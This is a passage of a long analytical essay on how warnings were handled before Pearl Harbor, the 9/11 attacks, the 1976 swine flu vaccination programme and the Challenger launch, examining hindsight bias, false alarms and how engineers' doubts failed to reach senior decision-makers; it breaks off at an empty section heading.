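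Noise may not be the whole explanation. In *Pearl Harbor*, a study for the CIA, Northridge blames national stereotypes and wishful thinking. According to the History News Network, Kimmel reportedly told a lawyer after the attack, in cruder words, that he had never thought the Japanese could manage such a raid so far from home. A commander who has ruled out an attack may miss the warnings even if he has few reports to read. The economist Thomas Schelling made a similar point in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, quoted by the History News Network, when he wrote that the danger lay in "a poverty of expectations" rather than in poor reading of signals. His list of the sources of surprise also included contingencies that "everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of", in a passage reproduced in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018).

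In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016) argue that analysts misread a signal they already had. The navy tracked Japanese ships by their radio traffic, and the fleet went silent before the attack. They calculate that this silence carried considerable information, and that commanders could have benefited from considering how much damage an attack would do, even if it was unlikely. Their advice to consider consequences as well as probabilities is sound, but they built their model some 75 years after the attack, when they already knew which signal to study.

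### Two lessons from Admiral Kimmel

The navy removed Kimmel from his command, and he lost rank. A congressional committee collected 39 volumes of evidence. In 1946 its majority found that, with more imagination, "someone should have concluded" that Pearl Harbor was a likely target, without specifying who.

Fischhoff discussed Kimmel's case alongside that of the Oregon prison warden. If Kimmel saw or could have seen the attack coming, he was negligent, and the lesson is to find better officers. If the attack was apparent only in retrospect, he was guilty at most of failing to prepare for every possible surprise, and the lesson is to spend more on preventing surprises or preparing for them. Fischhoff thought Kimmel might have done the best he could with limited resources, and that dismissing him would not help unless his successor was less likely to err in the same system. Fischhoff advised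 inquiries to ask first whether there had been an error at all.

Admiral Kimmel could not have worked out the target from what Washington sent him, but he knew from the war warning that war was close, and some precautions did not depend on knowing the target. Whether he took enough of them depends on his patrol aircraft, his crews and the strain of keeping them on alert, so rereading the intercepts cannot settle it.

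### The summer of 2001

On 11 September 2001, nineteen members of al Qaeda, Usama Bin Ladin's Islamist network, hijacked four airliners. They crashed two into the World Trade Center and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth came down in a field. Nearly 3,000 people died. The bipartisan 9/11 Commission published its report in 2004, and the chapter *The System Was Blinking Red* describes the warnings officials had received in 2001.

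CIA staff chose six to eight short articles for each issue of the President's Daily Brief. Between 20 January and 10 September 2001, more than 40 of these articles related to Bin Ladin, or more than one a week. If the brief came out six days a week, President Bush received between 1,200 and 1,600 articles in that time, so about three in every hundred related to Bin Ladin.

Officials below the President received far more reports. On 24 May alone, counterterrorism officials dealt with reports of plots in Yemen and Italy and an anonymous tip about a cell in Canada. The reports became more urgent in June and July, including one that something "very, very, very, very" big was about to happen. Most of them described threats overseas or gave no location. The 9/11 Commission could not say for certain that they were related to the September attacks.

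Officials acted on these warnings. They closed the embassy in Yemen, moved the Fifth Fleet out of port in Bahrain, put troops in six countries on the highest alert and started operations involving 20 countries against al Qaeda cells. Many expected an attack on the Fourth of July, but none came. On 27 July Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, told his superiors that the surge in reports had stopped, but urged them to stay ready.

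Much less happened inside the United States. On 5 July Clarke's group briefed domestic agencies, whose representatives understood that they could not send advisories to their field offices. The immigration service's representative asked for a summary she could share but never got one. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, believed that the FBI had told its 56 field offices to increase surveillance of suspected terrorists. But the FBI could later find only an April message, which did not order surveillance or mention a threat at home.

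### One brief and three leads

The President had asked several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States. In response, the CIA wrote the article "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US", which he received on 6 August. It was the 36th article that year on Bin Ladin or al Qaeda, and the first about a possible attack in the United States. Three other warnings that summer concerned particular people or places that somebody could have investigated. The 9/11 Commission traced how far each was passed on.

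| Warning | How far up it went before the attacks | Action requested |
|---|---|---|
| Brief of 6 August | President Bush | None |
| Phoenix memo, July | FBI headquarters, but no manager there saw it | List flight schools and contact them, discuss the theory with other agencies, seek access to visa data |
| Arrest of Zacarias Moussaoui, August | CIA director George Tenet, but not the head of the FBI | A warrant to search his laptop, and background from Britain and France |
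| Search for Khalid al Mihdhar, August | Deputy chief of a section at FBI headquarters | Find him, identify his contacts and possibly interview him |

The August brief was mostly history, although people often cite its title as proof that the President knew. It covered Bin Ladin's threats since 1997, a failed plot against Los Angeles airport and an uncorroborated report from 1998 that he wanted to hijack an aircraft to free prisoners. Its recent material included surveillance of federal buildings in New York and a telephone threat to an American embassy. It also mentioned about 70 FBI investigations related to Bin Ladin, which Bush told the Commission he had found heartening. The CIA had repeated the FBI's figure, and nobody asked what those investigations were finding. The Commission found no sign that Bush and his top advisers discussed the domestic threat again before the attacks.

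The Phoenix memo seems even more prophetic when summarized. An FBI agent in Arizona had noticed an "inordinate number" of people of interest to investigators at civil aviation schools, and suggested that Bin Ladin might be sending students there. The agent was mainly worried about a bomb on an aircraft and did not predict suicide pilots. He also counted aeronautical engineering as aviation training. The 9/11 Commission concluded that prompt action on the memo would not have uncovered the plot, although it might have made the FBI take the next case more seriously.

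That case began in Minnesota in mid-August, when Moussaoui, a French citizen with little knowledge of flying, paid to train on a Boeing 747 simulator. He had $32,000 in the bank that he could not plausibly explain, and he became agitated when agents asked about his travels and religion. Immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa. The FBI had to show that he was probably acting for a foreign power before it could search his laptop under the intelligence law. French intelligence linked him to a rebel leader in Chechnya, but lawyers at headquarters judged this was not enough.

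Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi were two of the September 11 hijackers. The CIA had followed Mihdhar to a meeting of suspected terrorists in Malaysia in January 2000 and knew that he had an American visa, but did not put him on the State Department's watchlist. In August 2001, an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA, who was reviewing the old cables in her free time at a colleague's request, saw their importance. The FBI assigned the search for Mihdhar to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead.

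### How the Commission dealt with its own hindsight

The 9/11 Commission quoted Wohlstetter's warning that a signal is always clear after the event in its chapter "Foresight—and Hindsight." It asked whether insights that seemed obvious in 2004 would have meant anything to officials before the attacks. To answer that, it recorded what people had believed at the time. Al Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans before the attacks. As far as the Commission could tell, no major national poll had asked about terrorism in 2000 or the first eight months of 2001. Even Clarke, writing a week before the attacks to push his superiors to act, imagined hundreds of deaths, not thousands.

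The Commission also thought that adding Mihdhar and Hazmi to the watchlist would probably not have been enough to stop the attacks, because al Qaeda had replaced other operatives who failed to enter the country. Clarke admitted that his policy advice would not have prevented the attacks even if the government had adopted it at once.

The 9/11 Commission found failures of imagination, policy, capability and management. After Pearl Harbor, intelligence agencies had developed methods for anticipating surprise attacks. Analysts were to think through how an enemy might strike, choose telltale signs of the most dangerous possibilities, collect intelligence on those signs and prepare defences. The Commission found that the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had not done this for aircraft used as weapons, and said the methods had not failed but "were not really tried". This criticism is fair because the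 standard existed before the attacks.

The Commission was less careful when it gave flight training as an example of a telltale sign the Center could have chosen. It chose this example knowing how the attacks had happened. A list drawn up in 2000 would also have included signs of truck bombs, boat attacks and poison gas, and flight training might have been far down the list.

Firmer evidence supports the findings on management, which were that agencies did not share what they knew and nobody had the job of putting it together. In June 2001, for example, FBI agents investigating al Qaeda's bombing of the warship *Cole* met a CIA analyst who knew about Mihdhar's visa. The agents saw photographs from the Malaysian meeting and asked why they had been taken. The analyst did not volunteer what he knew, and later said that he had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Mihdhar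 received a new visa two days after the June meeting and flew to New York on 4 July.

### Was the report too confident?

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, called the story of the missed attack "a product of hindsight" in a review for the New York Times, quoted in Memex's *Richard Posner on the 9/11 Commission Report*. He agreed that the Commission had found missed opportunities, but not that these proved systemic failures which a reorganisation could correct. Bad luck and a skilful enemy could also explain them. In his view, it is almost impossible to take effective action against something that has never happened. Nobody had hijacked an American airliner since 1986, and months before the attacks a senior defence official had written that the problem of hijacking was solved. Posner later developed the argument in a book, in which he called the Commission's analysis superficial and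 its organisational proposals unsound, according to the publisher's summary.

His argument is strong where prevention would have been burdensome. Before September 2001, airlines and passengers would have resented long searches against a danger that the aviation authority's analysts had called "an option of last resort" for hijackers. The argument is weaker for the search for Mihdhar. FBI agents wanted him because of his possible connection to the *Cole* bombing the previous October, so they did not need to imagine a new kind of attack to look for him.

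The report's defenders have mostly praised its record of events. Thomas Kean and Lee Hamilton, who led the Commission, wrote their own account of the inquiry, and Bookreporter's *Without Precedent* describes how they aimed for unanimity and tried to set out the facts without spin. Richard Falkenrath, a former homeland security adviser in the Bush White House, wrote in a review essay, *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004), that the first nine chapters "should become a basic text" for students and officials. He was much less impressed by the chapter on failures, which in his view shows neither how different policies could have prevented the attacks nor which officials were responsible. The wish for unanimity may explain the second gap. According to the History News Network, the Commission's general counsel said that the Commission had softened its criticism to reach agreement.

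Posner and Falkenrath are right to doubt that the 9/11 Commission's remedies would have stopped the attacks. But the Commission's report can establish that agencies failed to pass on particular facts without proving that passing them on would have saved anyone.

### General and specific warnings

A general warning indicates that harm is likely but gives no place, time or method. A specific warning identifies something someone can examine, such as a man in custody or a name on an immigration form. In 2001 the general warning reached the President, while the specific ones mostly stayed with the agents and analysts handling them.

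Officials needed both the general threat reports and the information about particular suspects to make sense of either. The FBI's acting director, Thomas Pickard, knew about the threat reports but not about Moussaoui. The 9/11 Commission found little evidence that concern about the threats had reached FBI staff outside New York, so the agents in Minneapolis were judging Moussaoui without that background. Officials had been able to combine the two kinds of information during the scare before the millennium. In December 1999 Jordan arrested 16 al Qaeda terrorists, and a customs agent caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives across the Canadian border for his planned attack on Los Angeles airport. The arrests were in the news, and for a few weeks the FBI shared information freely and some of what the intelligence agencies knew reached even local police.

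The Moussaoui case shows that sending specific warnings higher is not always enough. Tenet knew more about the summer's threats than almost anyone, and on 23 August he received a briefing on the case titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He saw no connection to al Qaeda and considered the matter the FBI's responsibility, so he did not raise it with the FBI or the White House.

### The four questions

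The number of similar warnings depends on which kind one counts. Clarke told the 9/11 Commission that warnings about al Qaeda and other terrorists numbered in the tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands. Nobody has published a count of how many proved true. There were far fewer leads that an FBI manager could follow up. The August brief cited 70 investigations, which suggests that one person could have read the material in a few days, although the *Cole* leads and field office memos would have added to it.

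The warnings before September 11 varied in strength. The Phoenix memo contained a theory and some suggestive numbers. The evidence about Moussaoui was much stronger and was recorded before the attacks. The agent on the case concluded that Moussaoui was an extremist preparing for some future act connected with his flight training. A CIA cable of 24 August called him a possible "suicide hijacker". When FBI headquarters complained that the Minneapolis office was trying to get people worked up, a supervisor in Minneapolis replied that he was trying to stop someone crashing a plane into the World Trade Center. But nobody had yet connected Moussaoui to al Qaeda, and the Federal Aviation Administration had said it was not unusual for people from the Middle East to train at American flight schools.

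Some checks would have taken little work, far less than tightening security at every American airport. The analyst who reread the Malaysian cables found the last important one on 21 August, and by the next day the immigration service had told her that Mihdhar was in the country. Ressam was already cooperating with investigators, and after the attacks he recognised Moussaoui from the Afghan training camps. Showing him a photograph in August might have supplied the missing connection, although it is easier to think of asking him now that we know his answer.

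The warnings stopped in different places. The managers named on the Phoenix memo did not see it until after the attacks. The Moussaoui case stalled on a legal test, and the acting head of the Minneapolis office decided not to raise it with more senior officials at headquarters. The analyst who sent the Mihdhar lead to New York marked it "Routine", which allowed 30 days for a response. She also kept experienced criminal investigators out of the search because she misunderstood the rules on sharing intelligence.

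These separate decisions stemmed from a lack of clear responsibility, which only the heads of the agencies could have fixed. James Pavitt, who ran the CIA's operations, told the 9/11 Commission that everyone involved was responsible for the Malaysian case, while the head of the CIA's al Qaeda unit said he had not thought it was his job to direct it. Tenet had tried to mobilise all the intelligence agencies in December 1998 with a memo in which he declared "We are at war". The director of the National Security Agency thought it applied only to the CIA, and CIA officials thought it was meant for everyone else.

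## The 1976 swine flu programme: a warning that was acted on and proved wrong

Anyone who studied only the warnings that came before disasters would conclude that officials should act on every warning. A fair test has to include a warning that officials acted on and that proved wrong.

In 1976 the American government acted on a warning of an influenza pandemic (a worldwide epidemic) and set out to vaccinate the whole population, but the pandemic never came. Joseph Califano, who became secretary of health, education and welfare the next year, asked two Harvard professors, a scholar of the presidency and a physician, to reconstruct the decision. Their book, *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), draws on official files, press reports and interviews. They admitted that they were choosing among imperfect memories "with the benefit of hindsight". The case is not typical of false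 alarms, since most are smaller and soon forgotten.

### The outbreak at Fort Dix

In January 1976 recruits at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, began to fall ill. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. The state's chief epidemiologist bet the senior army doctor that the camp had an influenza epidemic, and the doctor sent samples to the state laboratory to settle the bet. Some contained the common strain of the time, but others contained a virus the laboratory could not identify. On 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified the unknown virus as swine flu.

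Neustadt and Fineberg explain that experts had several reasons to worry. They believed that a virus of this type had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Nobody under 50 was likely to have antibodies to it. Its surface proteins also differed from those of the common strain, and leading specialists assumed that a pandemic always follows such a change.

Blood tests suggested that the virus had infected up to 500 recruits. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) puts the number at more than 200. State officials, the army, university researchers and the World Health Organization had all looked for spread between people elsewhere, but by March nobody had found any.

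### How the uncertainty disappeared on the way up

CDC's director, David Sencer, presented the findings to its vaccine advisory committee on 10 March. Most members seem to have privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2 and 20 per cent. They told Neustadt and Fineberg this later, but did not discuss the figures at the meeting. The committee agreed that manufacturers should produce a vaccine and that CDC should plan how to administer it.

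Sencer then wrote a nine-page memo for his superiors to pass to President Gerald Ford. He offered four options, three of them written to be rejected, and recommended a $134 million programme to immunise 213 million people in three months. He asked for a "go or no go" decision within two weeks, because manufacturers had to order the eggs in which they grow vaccine. One participant in the White House discussions recalled thinking of the memo as "a gun to our head", because it would leak if Ford refused.

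| March 1976 | Who was describing the risk | How they described it |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | Most committee members, privately | 2 to 20 per cent |
| 13th | Sencer, in his memo | A "strong possibility" |
| 15th | A senior health official, to David Mathews, the health secretary | "Unknown" |
| 15th | Mathews, to the budget director | Projections that the virus "will kill one million Americans" |
| 24th | Ford, to the press | A "very real possibility" |

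Ford tried to find out whether the experts disagreed. On 24 March he met a group of scientists that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, rival developers of polio vaccines. Everyone supported the programme in a show of hands, and nobody spoke when he asked for objections. He then offered to wait in the Oval Office for anyone who preferred to raise doubts privately. But many of the scientists thought he had already decided, and Sencer had telephoned one of them the night before to tell him when to speak. One scientist later regretted not having said that the government should wait until it was sure the threat was real. Ford announced the programme that afternoon. CBS News reported the same evening that some doctors and public health officials opposed it but were afraid to say so in public.

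Some of the uncertainty reached Ford, who told the public that nobody knew how serious the threat was. But he did not know that most of the committee thought a pandemic unlikely. Sencer and Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, had refused to put a number on the chance of one. Neustadt and Fineberg explain in *Reflections*, the last chapter of their report, that such doctors thought it unprofessional to express a judgement in terms they could not call scientific, especially in front of laymen.

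Mathews had also merged the chance that the virus would spread with the chance that it would kill as it had in 1918. Suppose an adviser put each at 2 per cent. The chance of both would be one in 2,500, and if a million people would die in the worst case, the expected toll would be 400. If the adviser put each at 20 per cent, the chance of both would be one in 25 and the expected toll 40,000. The second toll is a hundred times the first, though neither shows that making a vaccine was foolish. A president who saw both would have had good reason to ask what evidence could narrow the gap, and whether he could wait for it.

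### A programme with no point of review

Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the advisory committee, had raised that issue on 10 March. According to a New York Times reporter who was present, he asked at what point CDC would stop preparing to vaccinate everybody and store the vaccine instead. Nobody answered, and Sencer, who was chairing, did not pursue the question. Alexander was not among the scientists who met Ford.

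Neustadt and Fineberg argue that Sencer combined two decisions that could have been made separately. Manufacturers needed to know within about two weeks whether to buy eggs, but the government could have waited months to decide whether to vaccinate anyone. Because it decided both in March and set no conditions for reconsidering, later evidence had little effect.

By June there was a good deal of such evidence. In trials of a single dose in children, one type of vaccine gave many of them sore arms or fever, and the other did not immunise them. Children had been the main spreaders in earlier pandemics, so a programme without them would do less to stop one. Nobody had found swine flu spreading in the southern hemisphere, where the influenza season was approaching its peak. Sabin now wanted to store the vaccine and train volunteers to give it quickly if the virus returned. The advisers reaffirmed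 mass vaccination anyway, partly because state officials said their plans had gone too far to change.

The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended in 1977 that health officials decide in advance when to formally reconsider such a programme. Sencer objected that they had reconsidered the swine flu programme three times, in June, July and December. *Reflections* replies that the June and July reviews had nothing to measure the programme against, because nobody had written down in March what it depended on, such as one dose per person and no need for new liability laws. Neustadt and Fineberg thought Sencer should have named a trigger for starting vaccination, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

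Sencer had a serious argument against waiting. Air travel could carry the virus across the country quickly, and people need two weeks after an injection to become immune. One sceptical state commissioner claimed he could have vaccinated his state in six weeks. Even if he was right, full protection would have taken eight weeks, and CDC expected a pandemic strain to become widespread in less than two months. Waiting for a trigger would therefore have left many people exposed to the first wave. Alexander accepted this risk in an April letter to Sencer, but argued that later vaccination could still weaken the second and third waves. Which of them was right depended largely on the probability of a pandemic, which the officials had declined to estimate.

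### The injections and the side effect

The programme started late because the manufacturers would not bottle the vaccine without insurance. Insurers refused to cover them until August, when Congress passed a law requiring people to bring their claims against the government. Another false alarm helped the law pass. An unexplained disease had killed people who attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia, and for a few days officials thought it might be swine flu.

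Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later three people over 70, all with heart conditions, died shortly after being vaccinated at the same clinic in Pittsburgh. Nine states suspended their programmes, and news agencies began counting deaths. Donald Millar, who managed the programme at CDC, pointed out that among every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74, ten to twelve die each day. Laboratory tests found nothing wrong with the vaccine. Neustadt and Fineberg observe that CDC could have published Millar's figure before the first injection, since deaths of this kind were bound to happen somewhere.

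The next warning was correct. In November a doctor in Minnesota reported that a patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal paralysis, after vaccination. The state's immunisation officer, Denton Peterson, called CDC, where a physician showed no interest in a single case. Peterson found earlier reports of the same complication in the medical literature, and within a week heard of three more cases, one fatal. When he called again, CDC was also hearing of cases in Alabama. Its staff surveyed neurologists in eleven states and found signs that vaccination raised the risk.

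The evidence did not convince all of Sencer's advisers. But CDC could not describe an unknown risk on a consent form, and there was still no pandemic to justify taking that risk. Ford agreed to suspend the programme on 16 December. More than 40 million civilians had received the vaccine, twice as many as in any previous influenza season. CDC had found one human case of swine flu that it could not trace directly to pigs.

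By January, the CDC estimated that vaccination made Guillain-Barré syndrome eleven times as likely, but that a vaccinated person's risk was only about one in 105,000, with a one in 2 million risk of death. At those rates, about 380 of 40 million vaccinated people would have developed the syndrome and about 20 would have died. Roughly 350 of the 380 would not have developed it without the vaccine.

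### Were the officials judged by the outcome?

The officials expected people to judge them by the outcome, and this pushed them towards acting. In the spring a colleague warned Sencer what people would say if a pandemic came while the vaccine was sitting in a refrigerator. Mathews said afterwards that no politician could tell voters that the government had done nothing because the risk was only 2 or 5 per cent. Fear of later being accused of ignoring a warning can therefore make officials treat a weak warning as a strong one.

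Cooper and Sencer lost their posts after the change of government in January 1977. Neustadt and Fineberg write that Califano wanted to clean house and ruled Cooper out because of what he symbolised, whatever his record. Califano's deputy consulted outsiders, who thought that swine flu had made Sencer less effective, and told Sencer on 4 February that he would be replaced. The news broke three days later, while Sencer was presenting evidence at a televised meeting on influenza vaccine. Califano explained that Sencer had been director for ten years and that he wanted to choose his own director, but CDC staff saw the removal as a punishment. Califano chose William Foege, who had argued alongside Sencer the previous June against storing the vaccine. Supporting the policy had evidently not disqualified Foege, which suggests that Sencer was replaced because he was its public face.

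If the virus had returned in October, Sencer would probably have been a hero for the same memo. Some criticisms of him would still stand, because they were made before anyone knew the outcome. Alexander asked his question in March. In April the World Health Organization's experts, who had the Fort Dix evidence, advised countries to take measures such as stockpiling vaccine. Britain planned for high-risk groups and a small stockpile, and Canada's advisers recommended vaccinating about half the population. These countries had no outbreak at home, and most of those at the Geneva meeting lacked the money or facilities to copy the American plan. Even so, they come close to the neutral observers that Woods and colleagues want investigators to consult.

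In *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg accept that a government can start making vaccine at the first hint of a deadly strain, but call it a mistake to inject people without more concrete evidence than anyone had in 1976. That judgement fits the record well. They also list six problems that nobody warned Ford about, including serious side effects and trouble with insurance, and say that signs of each "were somewhere to be seen". This is less convincing, because investigators can say the same of almost any problem once it has happened.

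### What the false alarm cost

Besides the injuries and the money, the programme took staff away from other work. Some state officials had feared from the start that it would divert effort from measles and polio control. The advisory committee had given such drawbacks little weight. One member, Reuel Stallones, described its reasoning as a table with four cells, covering each combination of pandemic or no pandemic and programme or no programme. Only a pandemic without a programme counted as a loss, so he was in effect treating a false alarm as harmless.

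The effect on trust is harder to establish. In polls, the share of people who intended to be vaccinated gradually fell after the Pittsburgh deaths, although weekly injections rose from 2.4 million to 6.4 million by mid-November as more state programmes started. A television science reporter said that CDC had been almost the last federal agency his colleagues regarded as above suspicion, and that it had now "lost its innocence". Neustadt and Fineberg predicted that critics would accuse CDC of crying wolf when it next proposed something new in preventive medicine. They thought the programme might also have helped by making millions of people aware of influenza vaccine, but admitted that nobody had good information on this.

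Later writers have been more confident. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* quotes a claim that the events caused "an enduring public backlash against flu vaccination". Supporting that claim would require comparing attitudes before and after 1976 and separating the effect of the false alarm from that of the vaccine's side effect, which could have damaged trust even if the pandemic had come. According to Christopher Klein on History.com, Sencer and Millar named a third cause decades later, writing that protecting the manufacturers from legal claims had undermined confidence in the vaccine.

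### The four questions

Nobody knew how many outbreaks like the one at Fort Dix had occurred. Stallones told the committee that every new strain so far had led to a pandemic, but his evidence was only two or three pandemics. Specialists knew of those strains because they had spread. A swine virus that infected a few hundred people and died out would probably have gone unrecorded, and this one was discovered through a bet between two doctors. The experts had made the same error as an inquiry that counts only the warnings that came before disasters.

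The evidence in March showed that a new virus had passed between people in one crowded camp. That was enough to justify preparing, even though it did not show that the virus could keep spreading outside the camp or that it was unusually deadly. By June, after three more months without an outbreak, the case for vaccinating everyone was weaker.

Checking the warning meant watching for further cases, which health officials were already doing, and delaying the injections in the meantime. Delay would have saved little money, because $100 million of the $134 million was for the vaccine, which manufacturers had to start making at once. It would also have risked starting the injections too late.

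The warning went from the advisory committee to a full meeting with the President in twelve days, helped by a deadline that really applied only to the eggs for the vaccine. The chairman did not pursue the question Alexander raised, and Alexander was not invited to the meeting, so his doubts did not reach the President. James Cavanaugh, a White House aide, drew up the invitation list in consultation with Cooper, who consulted Sencer and other officials. Cavanaugh did not know Alexander, and the officials did not propose him. Professional loyalty held back other doubts. When Martin Goldfield, the New Jersey epidemiologist who had sent the virus to CDC, criticised the programme on television in April, a senior colleague told him that he agreed with much of the criticism but that the decision had been made and it was time to "close ranks".

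## Challenger and Columbia: engineers' concerns that stopped below the top

In the swine flu case, the doubts that failed to reach the President concerned a danger that never arrived. NASA twice lost a space shuttle and its crew of seven after engineers raised concerns but did not persuade the managers who could have acted on them. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986 because a rubber seal in one of its boosters failed. Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003 because insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch. Before both accidents, NASA had seen similar damage on flights that landed safely. An official inquiry into each loss recorded what managers at different levels had known.

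### Nine years of trouble with one joint

Each shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in Utah. Workers stacked the booster segments at the launch site and sealed each "field joint" between them with two rubber O-rings behind a layer of putty. At ignition, gas pressure had to push the first ring into the gap between the segments, and the second ring served as a backup. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission, traced the problem back to a 1977 test in which the joint opened under pressure, although Thiokol had expected it to close. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, objected in a January 1978 memo that warned of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure", but the Commission found no reply to it.

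In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring might not work once the joint had opened. It reclassified the joint as a part that had no backup and whose failure would kill the crew. NASA's rules required a backup, so headquarters had to grant a waiver. Michael Weeks, who signed it, recalled that people in the programme considered the boosters "one of the least worrisome things we had". Managers at Marshall and Thiokol went on assuming that the second ring would nearly always work.

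Hot gas first eroded an O-ring on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, and nobody raised the damage at the review before the third flight. When erosion recurred in 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. A laboratory test showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. NASA relied on that margin of about 5 per cent and accepted that erosion would happen from time to time.

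On 24 January 1985 a shuttle took off with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch until then. Hot gas blew past the first ring in two field joints and blackened the grease behind it. Thiokol told Marshall before the next flight that low temperature had made this more likely, and an 18-page analysis went to Marshall's shuttle office. By the time headquarters reviewed the flight on 21 February, Marshall had cut the analysis to a single chart. The chart left out temperature and described the risk as acceptable, partly because of "redundancy", the backup that NASA had officially stopped counting on in 1982.

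Thiokol then measured how well the rubber sprang back after compression. At 100°F the ring kept contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. In flight, the ring had a fraction of a second to seal.

### Boisjoly's memo and the launch constraint

In June 1985 Thiokol took apart a joint near the nozzle of a booster that had flown in April. The first O-ring had never sealed. Gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and had begun to erode the second O-ring.

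Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded by imposing a "launch constraint", which Marshall defined as a requirement to solve the problem, or show why it would not recur, before flying again. He waived the constraint for six flights in a row, and once more for Challenger. NASA's rules required Marshall to report constraints to the manager of the whole shuttle programme, but the Rogers Commission found no mention of this constraint or its waivers in any briefing for the pre-flight reviews. In December Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem, although its engineers were still looking for a solution. When the Commission asked one of them, Brian Russell, why he had recommended this, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff marked the problem as closed five days before Challenger's launch. Mulloy later called the closure an error.

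On 31 July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, wrote the memo that people now remember. He told Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, that the same failure could happen in a field joint. It would then be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and the result could be "a catastrophe of the highest order". Boisjoly asked for a dedicated team to fix the joint but did not ask Lund to stop the flights, and the passages that the Commission published do not mention cold weather. Even so, the memo seems to predict the accident when read afterwards.

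Lund responded within three weeks by announcing a task force, but it got little support. In October Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol manager, began a report with the word "HELP!" and complained that the company was delaying the task force "by every possible means".

NASA headquarters had heard about the joint by then. On 19 August, managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters on every known case of damage and described the lack of a good second seal in the field joint as "most critical". They still advised that it was safe to keep flying, and they did not mention cold in their conclusions. The Rogers Commission judged that this briefing alone was detailed enough to require a remedy before the next flight.

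### The evening before the launch

On 27 January 1986 forecasters expected about 26°F at the launch pad the next morning. Thiokol's engineers learned of this in the early afternoon, and at 5.45 p.m. they suggested by telephone that NASA delay the launch until noon or later. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, told his superior, Stanley Reinartz, to alert the programme manager, Arnold Aldrich. Reinartz confirmed to the Rogers Commission that he had decided not to alert Aldrich.

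A second telephone conference began at about 8.45 p.m. between engineers and managers at Thiokol in Utah, at Marshall and at the launch site in Florida. Boisjoly argued that the cold could delay sealing because cold rubber is harder. He compared pushing it into the gap to pushing in a brick instead of a sponge. If the first O-ring took longer to seal, he argued, the joint might by then have opened too far for the second to seal it. Lund concluded that NASA should not launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

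NASA's managers disputed this. Somebody pointed out that gas had also blown past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the damage on the cold flight had been much worse, but he could not quantify the effect of cold when asked. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that NASA might have to wait until April to launch. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against it.

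Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then recommended launching. When Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, nobody spoke. The Rogers Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety engineer to the call.

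The managers had reasons for doubting Thiokol's case. NASA officials told the Commission that the data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. A ring had sealed in two laboratory tests at 30°F, though not in a real joint. Even Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, who argued against launching, could see why NASA questioned the 53°F figure. But he could not see how NASA could accept a launch below 40°F, the lowest temperature in the motor's specification. Mulloy answered that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, because so much fuel would hardly cool in a few hours however cold the air was. A limit on the fuel's average temperature therefore did not protect a thin rubber ring near the surface.

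### How the burden of proof changed sides

At ordinary reviews, Thiokol had to convince NASA that the boosters were ready. Lund testified that on this evening, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He did not notice the reversal until several days after the meeting. One of Boisjoly's colleagues said the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe.

When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision to launch depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the data suggest that the chance of a fatal failure is between 1 and 20 per cent. The shuttle will stay on the ground if the people who want to launch must show that the chance is below one in a thousand, but it will fly if the people who want to wait must show that the seal will break, because the data support neither claim. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, pointed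 out to Boisjoly that he could not have proved that the seals would fail, because five of the six field joints on Challenger's last flight held.

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers gave way to please a major customer. Mason denied that NASA's remarks had much effect on him, and Lund remembered a calm discussion of the facts. Both men could have been sincere and the decision still wrong, because even in a calm discussion, someone who asks whether the danger has been proved will answer no whenever the evidence is thin.

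### What the senior officials heard

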